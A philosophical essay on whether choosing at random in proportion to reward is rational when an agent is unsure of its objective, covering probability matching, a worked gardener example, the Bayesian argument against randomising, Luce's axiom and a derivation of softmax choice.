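# Is it rational to choose at random, in proportion to reward, when you are unsure of your own objective?

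## Choosing by chance, and not knowing one's own objective

Probability matching means choosing each option about as often as it turns out to be right. Psychologists often illustrate it with a game in which a player repeatedly guesses the colour that a ten-sided die will show, winning a dollar for each correct guess. Seven sides are green and three are red. A player who always guesses green wins 70% of the time. A player who guesses green on 70% of the rolls and red on the other 30% wins only 58% of the time, because 70% of the green guesses succeed but only 30% of the red ones do (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

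Many people mix their guesses anyway, even when they know how many sides are green before the first roll. In *Resource Rationality*, a philosophical study of how agents with limited time and memory should think and act, Icard (2023) describes a version with two levers. One lever delivers the reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and people often pull them in about those proportions. Researchers have reported similar behaviour in animals, from ants to pigeons.

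In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) offered a reason why matching, which looks like a mistake, might be useful. They work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. One popular family of methods in that field produces programs that act partly at random. Eysenbach and Levine argued that this randomness suits problems in which the agent is unsure of its goal, and suggested that evolution may have favoured matching because creatures that coped well with uncertainty were more likely to survive. For example, if a cookie is in one of two jars, someone who always looks in the left jar may never find it. A doctor who cannot tell which illness a patient has will prescribe one drug, then another if the patient comes back. A household robot has to satisfy a user whose wishes it can only infer from the user's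 behaviour.

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, also call varied behaviour the rational response to uncertainty about the reward. They have in mind language models that work from ambiguous requests or learn from an imperfect measure of how good an answer is.

Matching is still not a good way to play the die game, because the player knows that they want dollars. At most, people match there out of a habit that helps them when they are unsure of their objective. It is less obvious whether the habit does help them in those situations.

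### Three forms of doubt about the objective

Objective uncertainty means not knowing which of several utility functions, goals or moral theories one's choice should serve. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The literature describes three main forms of objective uncertainty.

The tidiest way to represent uncertainty about one's own objective is a list of candidate utility functions with a credence for each, meaning the probability the agent gives to that function being the right one. The computer scientist Boutilier (2003) considered programs that make decisions for a user whose utility function is not fully known. Such a program can hold a probability distribution over the user's possible utility functions and score each decision by its average expected utility across them. This score is called "expected expected utility" because it averages over both the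 possible outcomes and the possible utility functions. The distribution can also change with experience. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes an agent that has no incentive to tamper with its own reward signal. The agent starts with a prior over utility functions and treats each reward as evidence about which function is the true one.

Sometimes an agent has a single, definite objective that only approximates the real aim. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the agent optimises a proxy because the designer's real preferences over outcomes are too complex to write down exactly. An agent that takes its proxy at face value has the wrong objective but is not uncertain about it. It becomes uncertain when it treats the proxy as evidence of what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes how a robot might do this. The designer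 wrote the reward function with a particular task and environment in mind, so the robot uses that context to infer a probability distribution over what the designer could have meant. It then plans routes that avoid states whose value is very uncertain. This cautious response to uncertainty about the objective does not require choosing at random.

The remaining form concerns morality. The book *Moral Uncertainty* opens with Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, but she does not know whether she has a duty to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an everyday example, choosing what to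 eat when unsure about the moral status of animals.

### The gardener's three beds

For example, a gardener must plant one bed for an employer who can't be reached. The gardener has credence 0.6 that the employer wants vegetables and 0.4 that the employer wants flowers. Bed A is all vegetables, bed B is all flowers, and bed C is half of each.

| Bed | Utility if the employer wants vegetables | Utility if the employer wants flowers | Expected utility |
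|---|---|---|---|
| A (all vegetables) | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B (all flowers) | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| C (half and half) | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A bed's expected utility is its average utility across the cases, weighted by the probability of each case. For bed A, that is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Bed C is a compromise, a single non-random choice that does fairly well under every candidate objective. An employer who wanted vegetables would have preferred bed A, and one who wanted flowers would have preferred bed B, so bed C is never the best bed in hindsight. But it is the best choice on average, because a mixed bed is worth 7 to the employer either way. If it were worth only 5, the gardener would do better with bed A. Many real problems have no compromise as good as bed C, and some, such as whether to build a bridge, have none because half a bridge is worth nothing.

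### Doubt about facts and doubt about aims

The philosopher Podgorski uses three examples to distinguish doubt about facts from doubt about what matters. A poker player does not know whether her opponent is holding aces or bluffing, and a doctor does not know whether a risky drug will cure the patient or kill him. Both lack facts about the world. A gourmet choosing between chicken and falafel does not know whether animals have moral status, and a complete account of how the chicken lived and died might not settle that question.

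By this test, some of Eysenbach and Levine's examples involve uncertainty about facts rather than aims. The person searching the jars wants the cookie but does not know where it is, and the doctor wants a cure but does not know the illness. The household robot and the gardener are harder to classify. We can describe the gardener as not knowing which objective to serve, or equally well as having a clear objective, pleasing the employer, but lacking one fact about the employer's taste.

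Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, ask how far this kind of redescription can go. In their example, a car buyer who does not know how fast or safe the latest Porsche is lacks facts that a fuller description of the car would supply. A buyer who has read every specification of the Porsche and the Ferrari may still be unsure whether speed matters more than safety. Perhaps there is also a fact about which the buyer really prefers, and some experimentation would reveal it. The gardener's case fits this pattern easily, since the employer presumably does prefer one thing or the other.

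Other cases are harder to treat as uncertainty about facts. Someone deciding whether to take up the violin or fencing cannot simply consult their tastes, because the choice will shape them. A violinist learns to appreciate one set of skills and a fencer another. Someone torn between helping a friend and pursuing their own interests is asking what they should prefer, and learning what they do prefer would not answer that. One could reply that there are moral facts, and that Alice's doubt about her £20 is just doubt about one of them. Bradley and Drechsler do not rule this out, but they compare it to sweeping dirt from under one part of a carpet to another, where it makes a bigger mound. Claims about what is good are much harder to settle than claims about the weather, so an agent who treats doubts about value as doubts about facts will seldom have precise probabilities to give them.

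The philosophical status of doubt about value matters less for choosing than one might expect. Dietrich and Jabarian, in *Decision under Normative Uncertainty*, point out that such doubt has the same formal structure as doubt about which person one will turn out to be, which Harsanyi and Rawls used in their theories of justice. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, examines the view that people should treat moral doubt more or less as they treat doubt about ordinary facts. Even if doubt about value is a distinct kind of doubt, Bradley and Drechsler see no need for a new decision rule so long as the doubt is mild, meaning that the agent can still make precise judgements. The agent's utilities will already reflect the doubt, so the agent should maximise expected utility as before. For instance, a person unsure which of two goods is better may prefer some of each to all of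 either, as the gardener does with bed C.

So one can treat the two kinds of doubt alike when two conditions hold, one of which is that the agent can put definite credences on the candidate objectives. When it cannot, Bradley and Drechsler recommend working with a set of utility functions. They mention several ways to score an option against such a set, including by its average or minimum utility, but do not say which to use.

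The other condition is that the utility functions share a common scale. Boutilier warns that the result of averaging them depends on how one writes each function down. In standard decision theory, multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change the preferences it describes, so an employer who rates the beds 0, 100 and 70 has the same preferences, in order and relative strength, as one who rates them 0, 10 and 7. But suppose the gardener writes the flower-lover's utilities on the larger scale and leaves the vegetable-lover's alone. Bed A still has an expected utility of 6, but bed B now has 0.4 × 100 = 40, and bed C has 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 70 = 32.2. The gardener therefore plants flowers, despite having learned nothing new about the employer. With a single employer, a natural remedy is to let the numbers stand for what the employer would pay for each bed. A common unit for rival moral theories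 is much harder to find, and Sepielli counts this difficulty among the most serious objections to treating moral doubt like factual doubt.

### Four rules for planting the bed

Given credences and a common scale, the gardener can follow any of several rules. One is maximising, which means always taking an option with the highest expected utility. Under this rule, the gardener plants bed C, which has an expected utility of 7.

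The other rules all involve randomising, which means using a chance device with chosen odds to make the choice. Under utility-proportional choice, each option's chance of being picked is its share of the total utility. The three expected utilities sum to 17, so the chances are 6/17 for bed A, 4/17 for bed B and 7/17 for bed C. The gardener might write A on six slips of paper, B on four and C on seven, then draw one. The average utility of choosing this way is 5.9.

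Softmax choice, also called Boltzmann choice, makes the chances proportional to the exponential of utility. The chance of option *a* is

exp(β × U(*a*)) / Σ exp(β × U(*b*)),

where U is expected utility and the sum runs over all the options *b*. Icard traces the rule to the psychologist Luce. The number β sets how strongly the rule favours better options. At zero every bed has an equal chance, and as β grows the gardener comes ever closer to maximising. With β = 1 the three exponentials are about 403, 55 and 1,097, so bed C gets most of the chance and bed B very little. The rule is then worth 6.6. With β = 2 the chance of bed C rises to 88% and the value to 6.9.

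Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability, on present evidence, that it is the best one. The gardener draws an objective at random, using the credences as probabilities, and then does whatever would be best if that objective were true. The gardener chooses bed A after drawing "vegetables" and bed B after drawing "flowers", and never chooses bed C.

| Rule | Chance of bed A | Chance of bed B | Chance of bed C | Expected utility |
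|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 0% | 0% | 100% | 7 |
| Utility-proportional choice | 35% | 24% | 41% | 5.9 |
| Softmax choice (β = 1) | 26% | 4% | 71% | 6.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 60% | 40% | 0% | 5.2 |

(The softmax chances add up to 101% because of rounding.)

A gardener who ignored the employer and gave every bed an equal chance would expect 5.7. Utility-proportional choice does only slightly better than that, and Thompson sampling does worse. Thompson sampling scores low for the same reason that the die game gave 58%. The gardener's random draw matches the employer's actual wish with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and each match is worth 10.

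These figures are for one bed, planted once, with the employer's verdict coming too late to be of any use. Thompson sampling is normally used for repeated problems, where the agent learns something from each choice, and these figures don't measure the benefit of that learning.

### One name for several rules

Writers often call all the random rules "probability matching". Eysenbach and Levine, for example, introduce the term for animals that choose "with probability proportional to expected utility", which is utility-proportional choice. Within a few paragraphs, they also apply it to their learning method, which chooses with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. That is softmax choice. They also describe the method as a form of Thompson sampling, assuming that the agent's beliefs have the same exponential shape.

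The habit is understandable, because several of the rules agree in the simplest problems. In the die game, a guess of green has an expected value of 70 cents and a guess of red 30 cents, so choosing in proportion to expected utility is the same as choosing in proportion to how often each colour comes up. Similarly, if the gardener has only beds A and B, utility-proportional choice, Thompson sampling and strict probability matching (choosing each bed as often as it is the right one) all give bed A a 60% chance and bed B 40%, though softmax choice with β = 1 gives bed A 88%. When bed C is included, utility-proportional choice and Thompson sampling also differ, because bed C has the highest expected utility but no chance of being the best bed.

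Some of the links hold only under special assumptions. Icard shows that softmax choice with β = 1 reproduces matching exactly if the utility of a guess is the logarithm of its probability of being correct. But die players are paid in dollars, and if utility is measured in dollars won, the same rule makes the player guess green on only 60% of rolls. Icard also proves that an agent who draws a utility function at random and then maximises it will follow the softmax rule if the random utilities have a particular distribution. The gardener's two candidate objectives do not have that distribution, and for them the same procedure gives the Thompson sampling row of the table. Another reading is that nobody randomises at all. If 60% of a town's gardeners are certain that their employers want vegetables and the other 40% are certain that theirs want flowers, an observer who sees only the totals will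 record a 60/40 split, even though every gardener is maximising.

Thompson sampling leads to different choices from matching even in the die game. As statisticians normally use it, Thompson sampling randomizes only when the player is unsure which option pays better on average. A player who has counted the sides of the die is sure, and so would guess green on every roll.

A defence of one rule is therefore not necessarily a defence of another. If drawing an objective at random helped the gardener find out, over several seasons, what the employer wants, that would be a reason to plant bed A 60% of the time for a while, but not to plant bed C 41% of the time. An argument for softmax choice is incomplete without an account of where β comes from. Eysenbach and Levine's own proof about unknown goals leads to yet another rule, in which the chances are proportional to the square roots of the credences.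 Under that rule, the gardener would plant bed A about 55% of the time and bed B about 45%.

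## The Bayesian argument that randomising never helps

None of the three random rules served the gardener as well as planting bed C. More generally, under assumptions that most decision theorists make, no lottery over a set of options is worth more than the best option in the set. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, calls this the Bayesian argument against randomisation. "Bayesian" here means that the agent assigns a probability to everything it is unsure of.

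The argument has five premises:

1. The agent has a credence for every relevant possibility, including each candidate objective.
2. The utilities under the different objectives share a common scale.
3. A lottery over options is worth the average of their expected utilities, weighted by their chances.
4. Nothing that affects how good the options are responds to the agent's choice, to its use of a coin, or to a prediction of either.
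5. The agent can carry out any plan it can describe.

The conclusion is that no lottery is worth more than the best single option.

The proof takes one line. Let U(*a*) be the expected utility of option *a*, let p(*a*) be the chance that the lottery selects it, and let M be the largest expected utility on offer. Then

Σ p(*a*) U(*a*) ≤ Σ p(*a*) M = M,

because no U(*a*) exceeds M and the chances sum to 1. The two sides are equal only if every option with some chance of selection is worth exactly M. A lottery that gives any chance to a worse option is therefore worse than the best option. For instance, a 60/40 lottery over beds A and B is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, which is less than bed A's 6.

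The proof still holds when the gardener is unsure of the objective, because U(*a*) already averages over the candidate objectives, just as it would average over the chance of frost. The gardener can check this by averaging in the other order. The 60/40 lottery is worth 6 if the employer wants vegetables, since it picks bed A 60% of the time, and 4 if the employer wants flowers. Weighting these values by the credences gives 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, the same as before.

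Icard also states a more general condition. Let V be any way of scoring lotteries, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be two of them. V is convex if, for every *r* between 0 and 1,

V(*r*δ₁ + (1 − *r*)δ₂) ≤ *r*V(δ₁) + (1 − *r*)V(δ₂).

If the score V is convex, mixing two lotteries never scores higher than the average of their separate scores. Expected utility is convex because the mixture's score always equals that average. Whenever V is convex, some non-random option scores at least as well as any lottery, so any case for randomising needs a score that is not convex. One such score is expected utility under the least favourable objective. Beds A and B each score 0, while a fair coin between them scores 5 because its expected utility is 5 whichever objective is right. But a non-convex score doesn't guarantee that randomising is better than not randomising, since bed C scores 7 and no lottery over the three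 beds does better.

### Hedging without a coin

Randomising differs from hedging, which means choosing a compromise such as bed C. The gardener can plant bed C without tossing a coin, and bed C beats every lottery over beds A and B because no such lottery can be worth more than 6.

Decision theorists call a randomised choice a "mixed strategy", which adds to the confusion. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, points out that such a strategy only gives each action a probability and does not combine parts of two actions into a compromise. Once the gardener's coin lands, the employer gets a bed of all vegetables or all flowers.

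Flipping a coin does not help even when the compromise is poor or, as with the bridge, there is no compromise. The best remaining option is still worth at least as much as any lottery over the remaining options.

### What it would mean to deny each premise

An agent may not have precise credences. Zollman describes a traveller choosing between a short trip with a tight connection and a longer, safer one. She knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%. The short trip is worth 1 without a delay and 0 with one. Suppose the long trip is worth 0.3 if the short one would have been on time and 0.7 if it would have been delayed. Some theorists say she should judge each choice by its lowest expected utility across her range of probabilities.

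| Choice | Expected utility if the chance of delay is 20% | Expected utility if it is 70% | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long trip | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Fair coin | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

By this standard the coin is strictly best. But if it lands in favour of the short trip, the traveller holds an option that scores 0.30, and she wishes she could flip again or had booked the long trip outright. Zollman reports that several defenders of imprecise probabilities reject the rule for broadly this reason. So giving up precise credences favours a coin only if the agent also adopts a rule that ranks flipping it above choosing outright.

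Without a common scale, nobody can calculate the averages in the proof, so the argument does not apply. This removes an objection to randomising but gives no reason to randomise, although some philosophers offer one when they argue for weighted lotteries between moral theories.

Someone might instead deny that a lottery is worth the average of its options. Zollman uses a theory from the philosopher Lara Buchak in which agents may give the probabilities of good outcomes more or less weight than expected utility does. In his example, option 1 pays −10 with probability 0.1 and 2 with probability 0.9, while option 2 pays 10 with probability 0.1 and −2 with probability 0.9. An agent who replaces the probability of getting at least each payoff with its square root values option 1 at about 1.4 and option 2 at about 1.8. A lottery that picks option 1 about 52% of the time is worth about 2.4 to this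 agent, more than either option, because the agent likes risk and the lottery adds some. But the agent then faces the traveller's difficulty, because if the lottery selects option 1, they will wish they had taken option 2.

Fairness can also make a lottery seem better than any of its possible outcomes. A father who can attend only one of his daughter's softball game and his son's concert may flip a coin to give each child an equal chance. Zollman notes that after one child loses the flip, the same concern for equal chances would support flipping again.

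The premise that nothing responds to the choice fails when somebody can predict the choice. In the well-known puzzle Death in Damascus, an oracle foresees which of two cities a traveller will go to and sends death to meet her there. If the oracle can foresee that she will flip a coin but not how it will land, flipping raises her chance of survival from zero to one half. Zollman argues that she benefits from the oracle's uncertainty about her action, not from her own, and that she would do just as well to head straight for one city if she could keep the oracle from foreseeing it. Actions that merely affect the world do not create this kind of exception. Opening the oven may make a soufflé fall, but it does so whether or not the cook flipped a coin first. The gardener's employer settled on vegetables or flowers beforehand, and that preference does not depend on how the gardener decides.

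The last premise matters mostly for plans with several steps. If a plan calls for a coin flip at each step, the agent could instead draw one complete non-random plan at the start, with suitable odds, and behave the same way. The proof then applies to whole plans, and at least one of the non-random plans does as well as the random one. But the agent has to be able to follow that plan, and someone who forgets which jars they have searched cannot carry out "left jar, then right jar". Icard shows that a coin can help an agent with limited memory.

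### Ties and options that cannot be ranked

If two options are exactly equal in value, every lottery over them has that value too. Suppose the gardener thinks vegetables and flowers equally likely and has only beds A and B to choose from, each worth 5. The gardener may flip a coin, but has no reason to prefer that to planting whichever bed comes to mind first. The coin need not be fair either, since one that picks bed A nine times out of ten is worth just as much. Zollman observes that in ordinary life, by contrast, people go out of their way to flip a coin and usually want a fair one.

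Such ties also break easily. If the gardener's credence in vegetables rises to 0.51, bed A becomes the better choice, and any lottery that includes bed B is worse than choosing A outright. A gardener who chose in proportion to reward would barely change the odds.

If two options are tied, a small improvement to one makes it the better choice, but if they cannot be ranked, it may not. Zollman's example is an academic who can leave early for a talk that matters to his career, or leave late and spend the morning with his family. If he has no settled way of weighing career against family, neither trip is better, but they are not equal either. If he regards both as acceptable, he may flip a coin, though he doesn't have to. If he instead scores each trip by its value under the least favourable weighting, both trips score 0 and a fair coin scores 0.5. He then has a reason to flip, but he would rather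 not see the result, because whichever trip it picks still scores 0.

The philosopher Chislenko raises a different problem about using a coin to break ties. To use one, a person has to choose a coin and decide which side stands for which option, and these choices are arbitrary too. If the person can make them without a coin, they could have made the original choice without one.

### Does a coin spare people regret?

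Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, answers that a coin has a benefit that other tie-breakers lack, because people feel less regret about a bad result when a coin produced it. Shao uses "regret" for the painful feeling, whereas the literature on learning usually uses it for a measurable shortfall from the best choice.

In Shao's example, a diner remembers that one of two restaurants suited their taste but not which one. The right restaurant is worth 10 and the wrong one 5, so either choice is worth 7.5 on average, as is a coin flip. The diner also expects some regret after a wrong choice, and Shao subtracts it from each average. If the coin reduces that regret, flipping it is better than choosing either restaurant directly.

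In a second version, the diner is 51% confident that restaurant A is the right one. Before regret, restaurant A is now worth 7.55 and a fair coin is still worth 7.5. The diner should therefore flip the coin if doing so reduces expected regret by more than 0.05, even though restaurant A is worth more before regret.

Shao gives three reasons to expect people to feel less regret when they choose by flipping a coin. People feel less responsible for a result that they can put down to luck. Someone who loses after flipping a coin can also think that another way of choosing might have lost too, whereas someone who picked between two tickets knows that the other ticket would have won. Finally, psychologists have found that people who always try to get the best feel more regret than those who settle for something good enough, and Shao thinks that coin flipping expresses and encourages settling for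 good enough.

The first reason is plausible for small decisions. The second depends on which alternative the person dwells on, since a diner who flipped a coin can still think "I should have gone to A". The third is a correlation between attitudes and feelings, and does not show that flipping coins makes anyone easier to satisfy. A coin may also add to regret. Shao mentions a New York judge who drew public criticism for flipping a coin to choose between sentences of 20 and 30 days. People who defend a serious mistake by saying they flipped a coin might expect similar criticism.

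Shao assumes, rather than measures, how much flipping a coin reduces regret, and the required reduction grows quickly. A diner who is 60% confident in restaurant A would value it at 8, so a fair coin would have to reduce regret by half a point. A gardener with only beds A and B would need a reduction of one point, or two points if bed C were also available. Shao accepts that someone who copes well with regret should take the option with the highest expected utility, and is tentative about the case for flipping when one option is better.

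Even if flipping a coin reduces regret, it is not an exception to the Bayesian argument. Zollman accounts for someone who enjoys flipping coins by counting "dinner at A after a coin flip" and "dinner at A after choosing it" as different outcomes with different utilities. Regret can be treated the same way, so that flipping the coin is another option with its own expected utility, and a diner who prefers it is still maximising. Reducing regret also doesn't require proportional chances. If any chance device brought the same relief, the diner who is 51% confident should use one that picks restaurant A 99% of the time, which gives up only 0.001 of expected utility.

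### When there is no more time to think

Icard defends randomising on two grounds. The first is that memory is limited. The second, which Icard calls "banal but unassailable", is that an agent sometimes has to act before it has worked out sensible credences or compared all its options. If the option that looks best at that point involves tossing a coin, the agent should toss it.

His example is a footballer taking a penalty, who wants to shoot to the side the goalkeeper does not choose. Predicting the goalkeeper might raise the kicker's chances above one half, but a goalkeeper who is good at predicting the kicker could push them below it. Picking a side at random guarantees an even chance of shooting away from the goalkeeper. The kicker has no time to find a strategy that would reasonably guarantee more.

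An agent unsure of its objective may often be in a similar position, because doubts about value seldom come with precise probabilities. But the rationale does not specify how likely each option should be to be chosen, and it applies only if a random option looks best. A gardener in a hurry would need less time to see that a bed with some of each will suit most employers than to work out the odds for a lottery.

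The physicist E. T. Jaynes went further, holding that for every randomised method there is a non-random one that gets better results from the same data but takes more thought. Numerical integration is one field that supports his view. The Monte Carlo method estimates an average by evaluating a function at randomly chosen points. Random points leave gaps and clusters, so spacing the points evenly by a fixed rule, as quasi–Monte Carlo methods do, often works better. American Scientist (2011) reported that this cut the time to value a type of mortgage security from several hours to a few minutes. Wolfram Science's *Randomized algorithms* lists integration among many cases where programmers have replaced a randomised method with a non-random one that is at least as efficient.

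The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave the mathematical reason in remarks that appear in *Can Noise Have Power?*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong. Once we fix the probabilities of a randomised program's inputs, at least one non-random version of the program does at least as well as the randomised program does on average. Another participant replied that knowing such a version exists doesn't give us an efficient way to find it.

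Jaynes faces a harder test when choosing in proportion seems to win. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Yudkowsky examines a program that combines yes-or-no predictions from several experts. Each expert starts with a weight of 1, and the program halves an expert's weight after every mistake. If the best of *n* experts makes *m* mistakes, a version that always follows the side with more weight makes at most 2.41(*m* + log₂ *n*) mistakes. Another version picks each side with probability equal to its share of the weight, and its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n*. With 16 experts and 10 mistakes by the best of them, the limits are about 34 mistakes for the first version and 19 expected mistakes for the second.

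Yudkowsky's explanation is that both figures cover the worst possible sequence of questions, in effect one chosen by an opponent who can anticipate the non-random program's guesses but cannot see the other program's coin. If the opponent could see the coin's results in advance, the lower limit would no longer hold. The premise that nothing responds to the choice therefore fails here, and the coin helps for the same reason as in Death in Damascus. Without such an opponent, Yudkowsky predicts that always following the heavier side will usually do better, just as always guessing green does in the die game.

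Jaynes's claim does not refute Icard's rationale. Icard accepts that more thought would often lead to a non-random choice, but a penalty taker cannot use a method they have no time to find.

### The problem with preferring a coin

Zollman is more sceptical than Icard about how often anyone should strictly prefer to randomise. His main objection generalises the case of the traveller who wanted to flip again. Suppose an agent prefers a lottery to one of the options in it, and the lottery then selects that option. The agent is worse off by its own standards simply because it has learned the result, which it would have preferred not to know. An agent who flips a coin only to break a tie never has this problem, because both options are as good as the flip.

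The objection is weaker when the benefit of flipping a coin remains after the coin lands. If the oracle in Death in Damascus cannot read the traveller's mind after the flip, the traveller can look at the coin and still be glad to follow it. Zollman also thinks the case of the forgetful agent may be the strongest argument for randomising, although such an agent can still come to disagree with its own plan partway through. He concludes that people usually want a coin flip for its side effects, such as an opponent's uncertainty or another person's approval.

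He does mention one use of a coin for people who are unsure what they want. The Danish poet Piet Hein advised them to spin a penny and notice, while it is in the air, which result they are hoping for. Standard decision theory has little room for this, because it assumes that people already know their preferences or that their choices define those preferences. But for someone who doubts their own objective, the hope is evidence of what it is, and once they have noticed it they can ignore how the coin lands.

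## What the chances should be proportional to

Under utility-proportional choice, the number of slips of paper the gardener used for each bed matched its expected utility of 6, 4 or 7. But utilities are partly a matter of convention, and another convention would have given different odds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the convention with three holiday destinations. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility must then lie three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, but the preferences don't otherwise restrict the numbers. We can write the utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff as 0, 0.75 and 1, or as 1, 4 and 5. Economists call such numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.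 Like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, they have no natural zero or unit.

A traveller who chooses in proportion to utility never picks Amsterdam on the first scale but picks it 10% of the time on the second, although the traveller's preferences are the same. The meaning of "in proportion to utility", like that of "twice as warm", therefore depends on where the scale puts zero.

The table shows what happens to three options when we add 10 to every utility, which moves the zero, or multiply every utility by 10, which changes the unit.

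| Utilities | Utility-proportional choice | Softmax choice (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 17%, 33%, 50% | 9%, 24%, 67% |
| 11, 12, 13 | 31%, 33%, 36% | 9%, 24%, 67% |
| 10, 20, 30 | 17%, 33%, 50% | 0%, 0.005%, 99.995% |

Adding a larger constant would bring the utility-proportional chances as close to equal as we like. Subtracting 2 would make the utilities −1, 0 and 1, which the rule cannot turn into chances.

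An agent that is unsure of its objective must choose a zero point for each candidate objective's utility scale. Suppose the gardener adds 10 to all the utilities of the employer who wants vegetables. The expected utilities of beds A, B and C each rise by 6, to 12, 10 and 13, so bed C is still the best by the same margin. But if the gardener chooses in proportion to expected utility, bed C's chance falls from 41% to 37%, and bed B's rises from 24% to 29%.

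Some quantities do have a natural zero. An animal can divide its time between two feeding places in proportion to the food it finds there, because "no food" is zero in any unit. The gardener could give a bare bed a utility of zero. The rule would then be well defined, but the gardener would need a reason to base the odds among the other three beds on a comparison with a bare one, and any bed worse than bare would have a negative chance of being chosen.

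Softmax choice does not have this problem, because adding a constant *c* to every utility multiplies every exponential by exp(β*c*), and the common factor cancels. But its chances do depend on the unit of utility, as the last row of the table shows. The agent would have to divide β by 10 to keep the original chances in that row.

### Luce's axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce took a different route to proportional rules. Luce asked how an agent's chances on one menu, meaning one set of available options, should relate to its chances on another. Let p(*a*, *A*) be the chance of choosing option *a* from menu *A*, and let *B* be a smaller menu, contained in *A*, that includes *a*. Luce's choice axiom is

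p(*a*, *A*) = p(*a*, *B*) × p(*B*, *A*),

where p(*B*, *A*) is the chance that the choice from *A* is one of the options in *B*. In other words, narrowing the menu in stages makes no difference to the final chances.

The axiom amounts to the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the requirement that the relative chances of two options do not depend on what else is on offer. To see how it leads to a proportional rule, take a diner who picks soup over salad with odds of 2 to 1, and pasta over salad with odds of 4 to 1. Give salad a weight of 1, soup 2 and pasta 4. If the odds stay the same when all three dishes are available, the chances must be 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The same procedure works for a menu of any length, so each option's chance is its share of the total weight:

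p(*a*, *A*) = v(*a*) / Σ v(*b*),

where the sum runs over every option *b* in *A*. Under such a rule, as *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) derives, a new option takes the same fraction of every other option's chance, and that fraction equals the new option's own chance. When pasta joins soup and salad, it takes 4/7 of the chance that each of them had.

The weights v need not be utilities. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, note that two sets of weights describe the same behaviour only if one is a positive multiple of the other. The weights therefore have a natural zero, which utilities lack. Softmax choice avoids this mismatch by using the exponentials of the utilities as weights, because adding a constant to the utilities then only multiplies all the weights by the same number. But any positive weights satisfy Luce's axiom,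 including the utilities themselves if they are all positive, so the axiom does not single out softmax choice.

The axiom doesn't require randomising either. Luce called it a "canon of probabilistic rationality" in 1977. In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) dropped his further assumption that the agent gives every option some chance. They proved that an agent then satisfies the axiom exactly when it first narrows the menu to the options it ranks highest, then chooses among those in proportion to fixed weights. A person who always takes the single best option therefore satisfies the axiom. They consider the further assumption too restrictive, partly because it can lead an agent to choose options that are plainly worse than others.

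### Pitis's case for softmax choice

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, tries to supply what Luce's axiom leaves out by deriving softmax choice from principles that a designer might want an agent to follow. Softmax is the standard model of random behaviour in reinforcement learning, where researchers usually use it because it works well in practice.

The derivation has to avoid the Bayesian argument against randomising, which assumes that a lottery is worth the average of its options. Pitis does this by distinguishing chance from choice. Chance covers whatever the environment imposes, such as frost, and a lottery of this kind is worth its average. When the agent itself selects an action, Pitis allows the situation to be worth more than the average, because an agent with its options open can change its mind. For example, it can keep learning and act on its latest estimates,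 which it could not do if it had to accept the result of a lottery.

Pitis then assumes four axioms:

- **Expected utility.** The agent ranks lotteries over non-random plans by their expected utility.
- **Dynamic consistency.** If two plans begin with the same action, the agent prefers the one whose continuation it prefers.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The relative chances of two actions depend only on the difference between their utilities (Policy IIA). An action's chance depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it (Value IIA).
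- **Monotonicity.** A better action always has a strictly higher chance than a worse one, and improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.

With at least three actions available, Pitis proves that an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if it follows softmax choice for some positive β and values each menu at

V = Σ p(*a*) U(*a*) + H/β.

Here H is the entropy of the chances, −Σ p(*a*) log p(*a*), which measures how widely they are spread. It is zero when the agent is certain to take one action, and largest when all the chances are equal. H/β is the "entropy bonus", the extra value the agent places on having a choice. In problems with several steps, the agent counts the bonus from each later choice when valuing an action.

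To begin the proof, suppose that an advantage of one unit of utility makes an action three times as likely as its rival. If *a* is one unit better than *b*, and *b* is one unit better than *c*, then *a* must be nine times as likely as *c*. But *a* is two units better than *c*, so an advantage of two units must always give odds of 9 to 1. In general, adding advantages must multiply odds, and only an exponential function does that. This gives softmax choice, with β equal to log 3 in the example.

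The next step finds the value of a menu. By Value IIA, removing an action that has chance *p* always costs the same amount, which we can call f(*p*). We can build up a menu of three actions by adding the second and then the third, or the third and then the second, and both routes must arrive at the same total value. Together with a similar condition for menus of two actions, this leaves only one possibility:

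f(*p*) = −(1/β) log(1 − *p*).

Adding up the contributions of all the actions gives V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βU(*a*)). For softmax choice, this equals expected utility plus the entropy bonus. The last step uses this value for every later choice in a longer problem.

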